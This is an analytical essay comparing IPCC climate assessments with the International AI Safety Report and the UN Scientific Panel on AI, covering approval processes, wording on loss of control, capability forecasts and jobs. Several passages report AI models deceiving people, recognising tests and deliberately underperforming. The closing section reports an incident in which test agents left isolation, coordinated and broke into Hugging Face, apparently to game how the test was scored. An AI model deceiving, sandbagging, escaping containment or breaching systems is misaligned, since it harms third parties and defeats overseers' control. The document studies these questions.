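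The multiplication is valid only if the lines of evidence have independent errors, because a mistaken assumption shared by two of them would count twice. Sherwood and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with other assumptions, including other prior probabilities. Their main 66% range was 2.6 to 3.9°C, and it stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C under plausible changes to the assumptions.

In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for climate sensitivity and restored the best estimate of 3°C. Some of the newest climate models had sensitivities above 5°C, but these results did not widen the range because the IPCC no longer took it directly from the models.

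A few researchers still disagree. Nic Lewis, an independent climate researcher, redid the calculation with different data and statistical choices and got a central estimate of about 2.2°C. Rice (2025), in *Climate Sensitivity*, thinks Lewis is too reluctant to ask why his work gives lower values than many other experts find plausible. The question is sensible, but if researchers ask it only of outliers, the field's estimates will tend not to change. A better reason to trust the new range is that evidence from different periods, with mostly different sources of error, counts against the same extreme values. People who forecast the behaviour of advanced AI have no comparable record of the past to draw on.

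### Ice sheets

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The 2007 range left out any future speeding-up of the glaciers that carry ice from Greenland and Antarctica to the sea, so its lower maximum did not show that the worst case had improved. The IPCC noted this exclusion beside the numbers. It said that faster ice flow might contribute another 10 to 20 centimetres, or more, and that it could not give an upper bound. The chapter *Uncertainty* calls the note on the exclusion "a wispy, flagging gesture" towards a serious conflict.

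*The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012), by Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Michael Oppenheimer, draws on interviews with IPCC authors and on IPCC documents to explain how this happened. In 2001 the IPCC thought it very unlikely that the West Antarctic Ice Sheet would raise sea level substantially this century. The following year Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Existing models could not reproduce such behaviour, so the old agreement fell apart and the IPCC authors could not reach a new one. The paper attributes this partly to the new observations and partly to the IPCC itself, including how it selected authors and how they worked together in chapter teams. Different people with the same evidence might therefore have produced a number.

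Oppenheimer and three other colleagues had already objected in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They accepted that the IPCC had been right to seek consensus on whether humans were warming the planet. They argued that, with that consensus established, policymakers also needed to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus could exclude. They wanted later assessments to cover structural uncertainty more fully, meaning the possibility that the models are wrong or incomplete.

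Leaving the ice out of the 2007 report was defensible, because no published model could supply the missing figure and a guess printed in an IPCC table would have looked like a result. But a planner who has to choose the height of a levee needs some figure, and many planners will use the one in the table. Because that figure leaves out the ice, their plans in effect assume that the ice will contribute nothing.

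By 2021 the IPCC had a better format. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. Separately, it described a *low-likelihood, high-impact storyline*, a physically plausible account of how things could turn out much worse, with no precise probability attached. In this storyline, Antarctic ice shelves break up early, the tall ice cliffs behind them collapse, and Greenland loses ice faster than expected. The IPCC said, with low confidence in the figure, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100. It drew on a model that included collapsing cliffs and on a study in which ice-sheet specialists estimated the probabilities themselves.

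Researchers still disagree about whether ice cliffs collapse in this way, but the storyline only required them to accept that the sequence was physically possible and worth describing. An AI panel could ask the same of its members. They would probably find it easier to agree on how a loss of control might unfold than on how likely it is, though they would have far less established theory to help them tell plausible sequences from implausible ones.

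### Scenarios without probabilities

Future emissions depend on decisions that people have not yet made. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contains 40 scenarios, each with its own assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC declined to say which were more probable. Its 2001 report used these scenarios and a range of climate models to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

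Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who had been in Madrid in 1995, objected in *Nature* in 2001. Policymakers have to weigh how bad an outcome would be against how probable it is. If experts do not give them probabilities, he argued, they will make up their own with less knowledge. Suppose four scenarios lead to warming of 2, 3, 4 and 5°C. A policymaker who considers them equally probable will put the chance of more than 3.5°C at 50%. A policymaker who considers each of the two cooler scenarios three times as probable as each of the two warmer ones will put it at 25%.

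Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that year. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and nobody can observe the next century more than once. Population, income and technology also affect one another, so researchers cannot simply assign a probability to each and combine them. They thought researchers should explore the whole set of possible outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

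Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument about repetition would also rule out the IPCC's probability range for climate sensitivity, because nobody can repeat the Earth's history. Yet the IPCC gives that range, and its guidance allows likelihoods based on expert judgement. Their argument about human choice is stronger. If the IPCC announced that very high emissions had a 10% probability, governments might relax or try harder, and either reaction would change the probability. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have this problem too, because the danger depends partly on what companies and governments do after reading the forecast.

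The IPCC avoids some of the difficulty by making conditional forecasts. It estimates how probable a given amount of warming is if emissions follow a particular path, but not how probable that warming is overall. Schneider would still have asked how probable the path was. In 2021 the IPCC again attached no probabilities to its main scenarios, although it did note that researchers considered the likelihood of the highest-emission ones low, given recent changes in the energy sector.

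### Too cautious or too alarming?

In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer argued that in uncertain cases like the ice sheets, scientists lean towards the less dramatic answer because they value restraint and dispassion and worry about seeming alarmist. As evidence, they compared past projections with what had happened since. Sea level had been rising near the upper limit of the IPCC's projections, and Arctic sea ice had been shrinking faster than most models had projected.

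The ice-sheet case can't count as independent support for Brysse and her colleagues, since three of the four also wrote the study of it. Temperature doesn't fit the pattern of overly cautious projections well. In 1990 the IPCC expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions kept growing unchecked. The world warmed by closer to 0.2°C per decade over the next few decades, partly because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the scenario assumed. The Himalayan glacier error, also an overestimate, was as dramatic as anything the IPCC has published. Brysse and her colleagues have good evidence that caution distorted some projections, but not that it distorts all of them.

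Other critics think climate research exaggerates. They point to RCP8.5, the highest of four emissions pathways that researchers developed in time for the IPCC's 2013 report. It assumes roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Many studies used it, often under the label "business as usual". In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this label misleading, because policies already in place pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100, whereas RCP8.5 leads to nearly 5°C.

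Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later that year, finding that its total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total. But the four pathways differ little over so short a period, so the match is almost no evidence about coal use in 2080. A better defence is that an extreme pathway makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variability, which is useful to researchers whether or not the pathway is realistic. But that usefulness doesn't justify presenting the results as what people should expect. Researchers planning the next generation of model runs have since proposed a lower top scenario, because they now consider the old one's emissions implausibly high.

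The critics on both sides can be right, because one group is discussing how scientists judge poorly understood physical processes and the other what they assume people will do. A study of coastal flooding could assume too little ice melt and too much coal use, and the errors might cancel. Correcting an assessment for bias therefore requires checking each number separately rather than adding or subtracting a standard margin. In both cases, the IPCC had given no probability, and readers filled the gap. They treated the ice as if its flow would not speed up, and RCP8.5, the highest pathway, as if it were the most likely one.

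## How the AI assessment bodies are set up and who agrees to their texts

People who call for an "IPCC for AI" usually want a body that governments will listen to. The Report and the UN Panel come closest. Like the IPCC, they review existing research and leave policy to others. But neither asks governments to approve its text, and that approval is the main source of the IPCC's standing with governments. Without that step, both can publish quickly, but hardly anyone is bound by what they publish.

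### From a newspaper article to two bodies

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They and several others also proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Its experts would regularly tell governments what AI systems could do and what risks they posed, but would stay out of policy.

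Governments agreed on something more modest a few weeks later, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, the British government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching a scientific report on advanced AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Britain commissioned Bengio to chair what became the *International AI Safety Report*, and his team finished an interim version for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025. AI then changed so fast that the team published two shorter Key Updates that autumn, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026.

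The UN reached the idea separately. In 2023 the Secretary-General convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts, to look for gaps in international discussions of AI. Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington writes that the group found the discussions lacked a basis in scientific fact. The group proposed a scientific panel, and in September 2024 member states promised to create one. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 without a vote, and the UN reported that the European Union's speaker was pleased by the consensus.

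Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Each year they must produce a summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they may add shorter thematic briefs. The Secretary-General chose 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants and sent the list to the Assembly as a whole.

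The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. According to the UN, the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest.

The members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. They released a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN meeting that receives the Panel's work. The first comprehensive report should follow in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

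In September the Panel issued its first thematic brief, about a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it at their yearly gathering in New York. It came out about ten weeks after the break-in. The IPCC has never worked nearly that fast, and it couldn't while governments had to approve the wording.

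### Who writes the Report and who only comments on it

The Chair leads a team of more than thirty writers. Bengio and colleagues list two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24, most of whom work at universities, think tanks or AI safety organisations. Specialists from outside the team review the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, made up of nominees from governments and international organisations, and to a group of senior advisers, who are prominent researchers. Civil society groups and companies also see it. The 18 industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

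None of these readers can insist on a change. The writers consider the comments and use them where they think it appropriate, and the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. The Advisory Panel gives "technical feedback only". Some of its members are civil servants, so governments can tell the writers what they think is wrong. The 2025 panel included officials from the US Department of Commerce and the European AI Office. But an official who dislikes a sentence in the Report has to persuade the writers to change it, whereas a delegate at an IPCC plenary can hold out until the others agree to delete it.

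The IPCC also publishes its authors' answers to comments. Bengio and colleagues describe their review process but do not mention a similar record. Such a record would be useful because AI companies were among the reviewers, and it would let outsiders see which comments the writers rejected and why.

The writers may also cite work that has not been peer-reviewed. A report limited to peer-reviewed papers would mostly describe systems that people had stopped using, because companies replace their models every few months and a journal can take longer than that to review a paper. But allowing other sources means that some of the evidence comes from companies' tests of their own products. The IPCC also allows sources that have not been peer-reviewed, and its error about Himalayan glaciers came from one of them.

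According to the Report's 2025 disclaimer, the text did not represent the views of anyone involved. In the 2026 version, it "does not *necessarily* represent" them. The new wording is more accurate, because Bengio presumably agrees with most of a document he oversaw, but readers can't tell from it which sentences a given contributor accepts. The senior advisers in 2026 included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI may threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many such warnings. Their presence shows that the Chair consulted people who disagree, but not that they reached agreement.

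### What the UN Panel's members agree to

According to its disclaimer, the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The Panel produced the report in only three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than sixty times online.

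The disclaimer does not specify how much agreement a "broad consensus" requires. Most people would still use the phrase if two of the 40 members had rejected a finding, but they might hesitate if twelve had. The published text would look the same in both cases. After the vote in February, Britain's delegate had already urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the rules. In describing the process, the preliminary report gives the number of meetings but does not explain how the members dealt with disagreement.

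Ressa told reporters that the Panel was deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule keeps out claims that only a few members believe, but it could also keep out a serious danger on which experts are evenly split, much as the IPCC's sea-level range in 2007 left out faster ice flow. The Panel reduced this problem by listing questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, such as how far AI could help someone deliberately cause a pandemic.

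The consensus covers the report but not the co-chairs' statements to the press about it. In the UN's announcement of 1 July, Ressa calls the risks "to our species" too high, but nothing suggests that the other 39 members agreed to that sentence. The announcement of the September brief attributes the brief's conclusions to the whole Panel without stating how many members endorsed them.

The Panel's rules appear to give it strong independence from governments. The UN's *FAQ* says that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the Panel's findings, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the members on content. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain helped pay for the preliminary report, as did the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

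The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and 19 are women. This gives it a good deal of the diversity that Miller looks for in a trustworthy consensus. But it shares people with the Report, including Bengio, who leads both. Among the UN Panel's other members, Hoda Heidari wrote for the Report's 2025 edition, Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory panel, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to both editions. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, represented the UN on the Report's advisory panel in 2025. The UN Panel's members also cite the Report several times and have adopted its idea of an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must act before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late.

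Some overlap is inevitable because only a limited number of people know this research well. But it weakens any argument that relies on two international bodies reaching the same conclusion, because a mistake they share would be counted twice, as with the evidence on climate sensitivity.

### Why the United States is missing from the 2026 Report

Thirty countries nominated members of the advisory panel for the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. All of them except the United States did so again for the 2026 report, leaving 29.

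Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but had declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked for its reasons. The officials may have objected to something in the text, or the government may simply have been withdrawing from international commitments, as it had in January 2026 when it left the Paris Agreement and the World Health Organization.

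An American objection at the UN later that February makes the second explanation more likely. The American delegate called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel had not yet met, so she can't have been objecting to its findings. This is only indirect evidence about the Report, which is not a UN document, and the two decisions may have had different causes.

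At the IPCC, such a refusal could have held up publication, but the Report lost only one name from a list. American companies still reviewed the drafts, and American academics wrote much of the text. Two Americans sit on the UN Panel, and the United States sent officials to the Global Dialogue in July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes their participation as "at the working level", with a speech about AI adoption and economic growth.

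The loss of US support matters more for what happens after publication. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN Panel, so no other government could do as much with the findings. Yet the United States has not given the Report even the weak form of support that the other 29 countries gave.

### The three bodies compared

| | IPCC | The Report | UN Panel |
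|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Several hundred researchers whom the Bureaus select | Over 30 writers led by the Chair | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the summary | The Chair | The members, by "broad consensus" |
| Whom it binds | Nobody legally, but governments seldom reopen wording they have approved | Nobody | Nobody, and members need not endorse every point |
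| What counts as evidence | Mainly peer-reviewed research, with other sources under extra checks | Research with or without peer review | Existing research, including preprints, company documents and news reports |
| How often | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with Key Updates | Once a year, with thematic briefs |
| What it leaves out | Policy recommendations | Policy recommendations and AI built for a single task; since 2026 also bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright | Policy recommendations and military AI |

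How each text is approved explains most of the other rows in the table. A text that needs only the Chair's consent, or that of 40 people, can appear every year and draw on experiments from the previous month. That isn't possible when 195 governments must consent, but those governments will find the text awkward to dispute later.

The two bodies also exclude topics for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Report's scope in 2026 partly to complement the UN Panel, which covers the broader effects of AI on society. The UN Panel does not cover military AI because the General Assembly ruled it out. The Panel's members read this strictly and have set aside even the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. Governments are not allowed to change the Panel's text, but they decided in advance that it would not discuss how their armed forces use AI.

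### Does AI need an IPCC?

In the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere argued that no single institution could bring the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. They recommended two complementary tracks. One, meant to provide legitimacy, was a set of broad UN reports produced with close involvement from member states. The other, meant to be faster, was a yearly assessment of the risks of advanced AI by independent scientists. The paper included a note that its many authors did not necessarily agree with every point.

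Two tracks now exist, but the UN's differs from the one Pouget and Dennis had in mind because member states have no say over the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a stronger form of approval. An Advisory Council would approve each report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority, and the same majority could amend the wording. The researchers hoped this would win political support. If governments sat on such a council, none of them could block a sentence alone, as Saudi Arabia did with the one about fossil fuels. But a majority vote is a poor way to decide what the evidence shows. The IPCC's authors can at least refuse a change they consider false, and under majority rule a report's authors would need an explicit right to do so.

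The two tracks are also harder to keep apart than the plan suggests. The Report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, and the UN Panel then devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, which is one of those risks. The two define the term differently. The Report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, while the Panel's requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Agents that operated outside human control for a weekend and were then easily shut down might meet the Panel's definition but not the Report's. Unless the two bodies settle on one meaning, people will quote them as disagreeing when they agree, or the reverse.

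Bommasani's complaint that nobody was forming a consensus is about what such bodies are for. He belongs to the Report's writing group, so his praise for it as a synthesis is not fully independent, but his criticism is perhaps more credible. Some of the governments behind the Report had hoped for more than a synthesis. In their foreword to the 2025 edition, the British and French ministers called it part of an effort "to drive global scientific consensus". Researchers did reach one shared position that year, the Singapore Consensus, but it was about which safety research to do first.

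The UN Panel's forty members, who have different backgrounds, met more than sixty times and produced a text that they broadly accept. This is much closer to what Bommasani wanted than anything that existed when he wrote, but the filter that Ressa described is a reason to doubt that it fills the gap. A group can agree on a text by removing whatever its members dispute, without anyone changing their mind. We would need to know what the members thought beforehand to tell whether the meetings formed a consensus. If they wrote down private estimates before the first meeting, as the IPCC advises its authors to do, and again after the last one, they could show how far their views had moved.

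The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes an IPCC for AI in any form. A body with official standing can make one camp's opinion look like the settled view of the field, and politicians can then use its authority to justify rules that the evidence does not require. Critics can already point to the UN Panel's preliminary report, which describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for talks between AI developers and governments, even though the Panel's reports must not prescribe policy. When the report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to delay common rules.

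Without an official assessment body, governments would hear about AI risk mainly from companies that sell AI and campaigners who want to restrict it, and most governments could not check the claims of either. According to the UN Panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Opponents could answer that several competing reviews would serve these countries better than one official review. This is a fair argument for having two bodies, though a weaker one while the same person leads both.

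Participants in a 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling worried about pressure towards low risk estimates. Companies and governments can exert such pressure without a veto. Companies decide how much outsiders can learn about their newest models, so writers may hesitate to annoy them. Governments that want AI investment would rather not read that AI is dangerous, and the General Assembly can reconsider the UN Panel's terms of reference in 2027.

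Bengio and colleagues stress in reply that the writers had full discretion over the Report's content, and there is no sign that anyone made them lower a number. There is also pressure to raise the numbers, since several of the writers work for organisations that aim to reduce AI risk, and a body that governments created to study risks has some incentive to find them. We can't assume that the two pressures cancel out. Private estimates would help here too, because if the writers' own figures were consistently higher or lower than the published ones, the writers would at least know which pressure was stronger.

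## What the AI assessments say where experts disagree

Any attempt to slant these reports would show most in the passages on disputed questions. Experts differ sharply over whether people might lose control of AI systems, how capable the systems will be by 2030, and how they will affect jobs. On each question, a report can state a finding that its writers share, describe a split among experts, set out a range of scenarios, or say that evidence is missing. The AI reports do all four, sometimes within a paragraph, so a single quoted sentence can mislead. They mostly state findings about present systems and report disagreement about future ones. This division would be sensible if AI changed more slowly, but the systems they describe as present are out of date within months.

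### Loss of control in four texts

| Text | Wording | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | The likelihood of extreme failures "remains highly contentious" | Reported split |
| 2025 edition | "Broad consensus" that current AI lacks the capabilities; opinion on the next several years "varies greatly" | Shared finding about the present, reported split about the future |
| 2026 edition | Current systems "lack the capabilities"; opinion still "varies greatly" | The same, plus a gap in evidence about how today's abilities will develop |
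| UN Panel, July 2026 | Reliable methods for keeping control "are lacking" | Shared finding about methods, with no split reported |

The first version of the Report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), describes researchers as divided over loss of control. Some thought it deserved consideration, while others saw little progress towards systems that could pose the danger. Because there was so little research, the report accepts expert opinion as a guide, but it warns that such opinion "cannot replace research". It cites the 2023 extinction statement as a sign of concern among researchers and acknowledges that the statement does not mention loss of control.

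The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found that experts agreed current systems could not pose a risk of loss of control, but disagreed about the next several years. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. According to the report, if progress is extremely rapid, it cannot be ruled out that AI will develop the necessary capabilities within several years, and if progress is slower, that is unlikely. This is useful because it shows that much of the disagreement is about speed. But the same edition says that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, so readers still have no estimate of how likely loss of control is.

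In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues kept the finding about current systems but reduced the three groups of experts to two. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, and others consider it likely enough to merit attention, given how severe it could be. This summary no longer lists the experts who think it likely as a separate group, so the second group could include both someone who puts the probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 80%. It also no longer refers to the next several years. The edition's list of updates mentions neither change.

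The 2026 edition explains the split better than its predecessor. Experts differ over what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people's intentions, and where people will deploy them. Deployment matters because an agent with access to cloud computers, for example, has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. The 2026 edition was fairly definite that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible", since agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles.

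Five months later the UN Panel wrote that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems were lacking. It added that there were "no scientific guarantees" that agents would follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. The Panel is supposed to document disagreements as well as consensus, but its passages on loss of control do not mention the experts who find the idea implausible. Loss of control is also missing from the Panel's list of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, though the Panel presents that list only as examples.

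### Did the evidence change?

The February and July texts address different questions, so their differences need not reflect a change of mind. The summary by Bengio and his co-writers says that current AI systems are not capable enough to escape human control, while the Panel's summary says that current safeguards are inadequate for more capable systems. The 2026 edition contains both points, since it also describes alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, as an open scientific problem, and research on controlling misaligned systems as nascent.

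There was little new evidence about control itself. The Report had considered research published before December 2025. The Panel cites Park and colleagues (2024), Needham and colleagues (2025) and van der Weij and colleagues (2025) to show that models deceive people, recognise when someone is testing them and can deliberately do badly on tests, but all three papers were out by then. The newer evidence was about capability. According to the UN Panel, Firefox's makers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, because advanced models had helped to find them. Abilities like this make control more important, but they do not show whether control methods work.

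Scope probably explains the difference in wording better than authorship does. Bengio chaired the Report and co-chairs the Panel, and the Panel's 40 members, who had to agree, might have been expected to choose milder wording than the Report's writing team, whose chair had the last word. Perhaps the Panel's members found it easier to agree that good methods do not exist than to agree on how likely a disaster is. The Panel calls the methods "lacking" in its executive summary but writes that they "remain underdeveloped" in its detailed findings. Many readers will see only the summary's stronger wording.

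The definition of loss of control has also changed. The 2025 edition requires only that there be "no clear path" to regaining control. The main text of the 2026 edition introduces the stricter definition described earlier, but the executive summary keeps the older wording. *The Loss of Control Playbook (2025)*, a study of how to define the term and prepare for the danger, found no adequate basis for a common definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. Even so, California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report loss of control as a critical safety incident, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk.

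### Capabilities by 2030

The 2026 edition presents a range of possible future capabilities. It says developers could technically keep increasing the inputs to AI at the current rate until around 2030. The computing power behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and five more years of that would multiply it by roughly 3,000. The experts disagree about how much this would improve AI's capabilities.

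Bengio and his co-writers worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, to include four scenarios:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Passenger aircraft speed after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can work on a computer but has trouble learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
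| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Computer chips over five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive work | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The Report calls all four scenarios plausible but gives them no probabilities, much as the IPCC gave none to its emissions scenarios. The omission is harder to justify for AI. Emissions depend largely on what people decide to do. The pace of AI also depends on decisions, such as how much companies invest, but whether current methods will run into fundamental limits is a fact about the technology that doesn't depend on anyone's decisions. Climate sensitivity is a similar kind of fact, and the IPCC does give probabilities for it. Schneider's complaint about the emissions scenarios therefore applies with more force here. Two ministers could both cite the Report while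 one gives the fourth scenario a 2% chance and the other gives it 40%, and they would plan very differently.

Bengio and colleagues did include probabilities for narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. They gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% of them by 2030. Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study of whether AI might advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a median probability of 20%, while generalists with good forecasting records gave it 8%. That estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperformed human researchers on projects lasting a month. This is the most informative report of a split in the passages on future capabilities, because it includes both the size of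 the gap between the groups and a development that would change their minds.

Most of the other disagreements come without figures for how many experts hold each view. The 2026 edition's account of its method sets out no confidence scale like the IPCC's. Its sections on these three questions use "plausible", "likely" and "some experts" in their ordinary senses, so "some experts" could mean a twentieth of the field or half of it.

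The writers could have borrowed the simpler part of the IPCC's system without inventing probabilities. They might have rated the evidence on the likelihood of loss of control as limited and the agreement as low, and given higher ratings to the finding about current systems. Readers would then see at once that these adjacent claims in the summary have very different support.

### Jobs

Data on employment are available, but the assessments' conclusions have become more tentative. In 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* warned that many people could lose their current jobs, but added that many economists expected new work to offset the losses partly or even completely. The 2026 edition gives equal space to the view of some economists that wages and employment will fall considerably if AI outperforms people at nearly everything. The UN Panel lists the question as a gap because research "does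 not allow a clear conclusion" about the shape of the effects.

The studies behind these statements report mixed results on employment. Bengio and his co-writers cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI but held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT appeared. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

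The Panel draws a conclusion that such studies don't support well. It contrasts a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs with effects near zero in Denmark, and calls this evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers one age group, and the Panel gives no Danish figure for the same group. The 2026 edition of the Report found no effect in the overall American figures either. The contrast may therefore be between young workers and the whole workforce rather than between the two countries.

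The two bodies also explain the disagreement among economists differently. According to the Report, much of it comes from different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. If so, the dispute about jobs is largely a dispute about AI's capabilities. The Panel, however, cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and forecasters in which most of the disagreement remained when respondents considered the same scenario for AI progress. The Panel concludes that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI.

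Both explanations could be right, because the survey's main figures are for 2030 and the Report discusses what happens eventually. Over a few years, how quickly firms adopt AI may matter more than how capable it is. In the long run, though, economists who expect AI to be able to do nearly everything are unlikely to agree about wages with those who don't. Agreement about capabilities would therefore do more to settle the argument about jobs in the long run than the one about this decade.

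### How quickly the texts age

The Report's statements about current AI abilities have become outdated fastest. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) announced shorter updates between editions, writing that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication" and that significant changes could come within months, sometimes weeks.

In February 2026 the Report said that agents could reliably (in about 80% of attempts) complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The length of tasks they could complete this reliably had been doubling every seven months, so the Report projected that it would reach several hours in 2027 or 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures of June 2026, the longest measured length was already about three hours by May.

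Going from half an hour to three hours takes about 2.6 doublings, or a year and a half at seven months each. Even at the faster recent rate the UN Panel uses, a doubling every 4.6 months, it would take about a year. The three-hour result came about half a year after the Report's cut-off for evidence. Two measurements are too few to establish a reliable trend, and the half-hour figure may have been somewhat old when the Report used it. But a reader who relied on the Report's projection would have been surprised within months of its publication.

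The forecasts for FrontierMath were no more accurate. The Panel reports that the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, whereas experts had seen an even chance of reaching 75% by 2030. The comparison is rough because the Panel's figure may cover a different set of problems from the one in the forecast. The OECD scenario with the least progress also looks dated. In it, systems in 2030 can do tasks lasting hours but do them unreliably, which is a fair description of the systems of spring 2026. That scenario could still come true, but only if progress stalled immediately.

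Some of the evidence was already old at publication. Bengio and colleagues show results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to illustrate how well models can copy themselves to new computers, but their report lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among its examples of current models.

The descriptions of disagreement have hardly dated. Both full editions state that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly, and both call the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous". The shared finding that current systems cannot escape control is the most reassuring in the Report, but it is harder to rely on over time. It rests partly on those systems' inability to work alone for long, so it should be treated as valid only for a limited period. A government that quotes the February finding in the autumn is quoting a judgement about systems that companies have since replaced.

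### The July 2026 break-in

The argument about control gained a real example in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in August on how the agents had behaved. They were taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking skills and should have been isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

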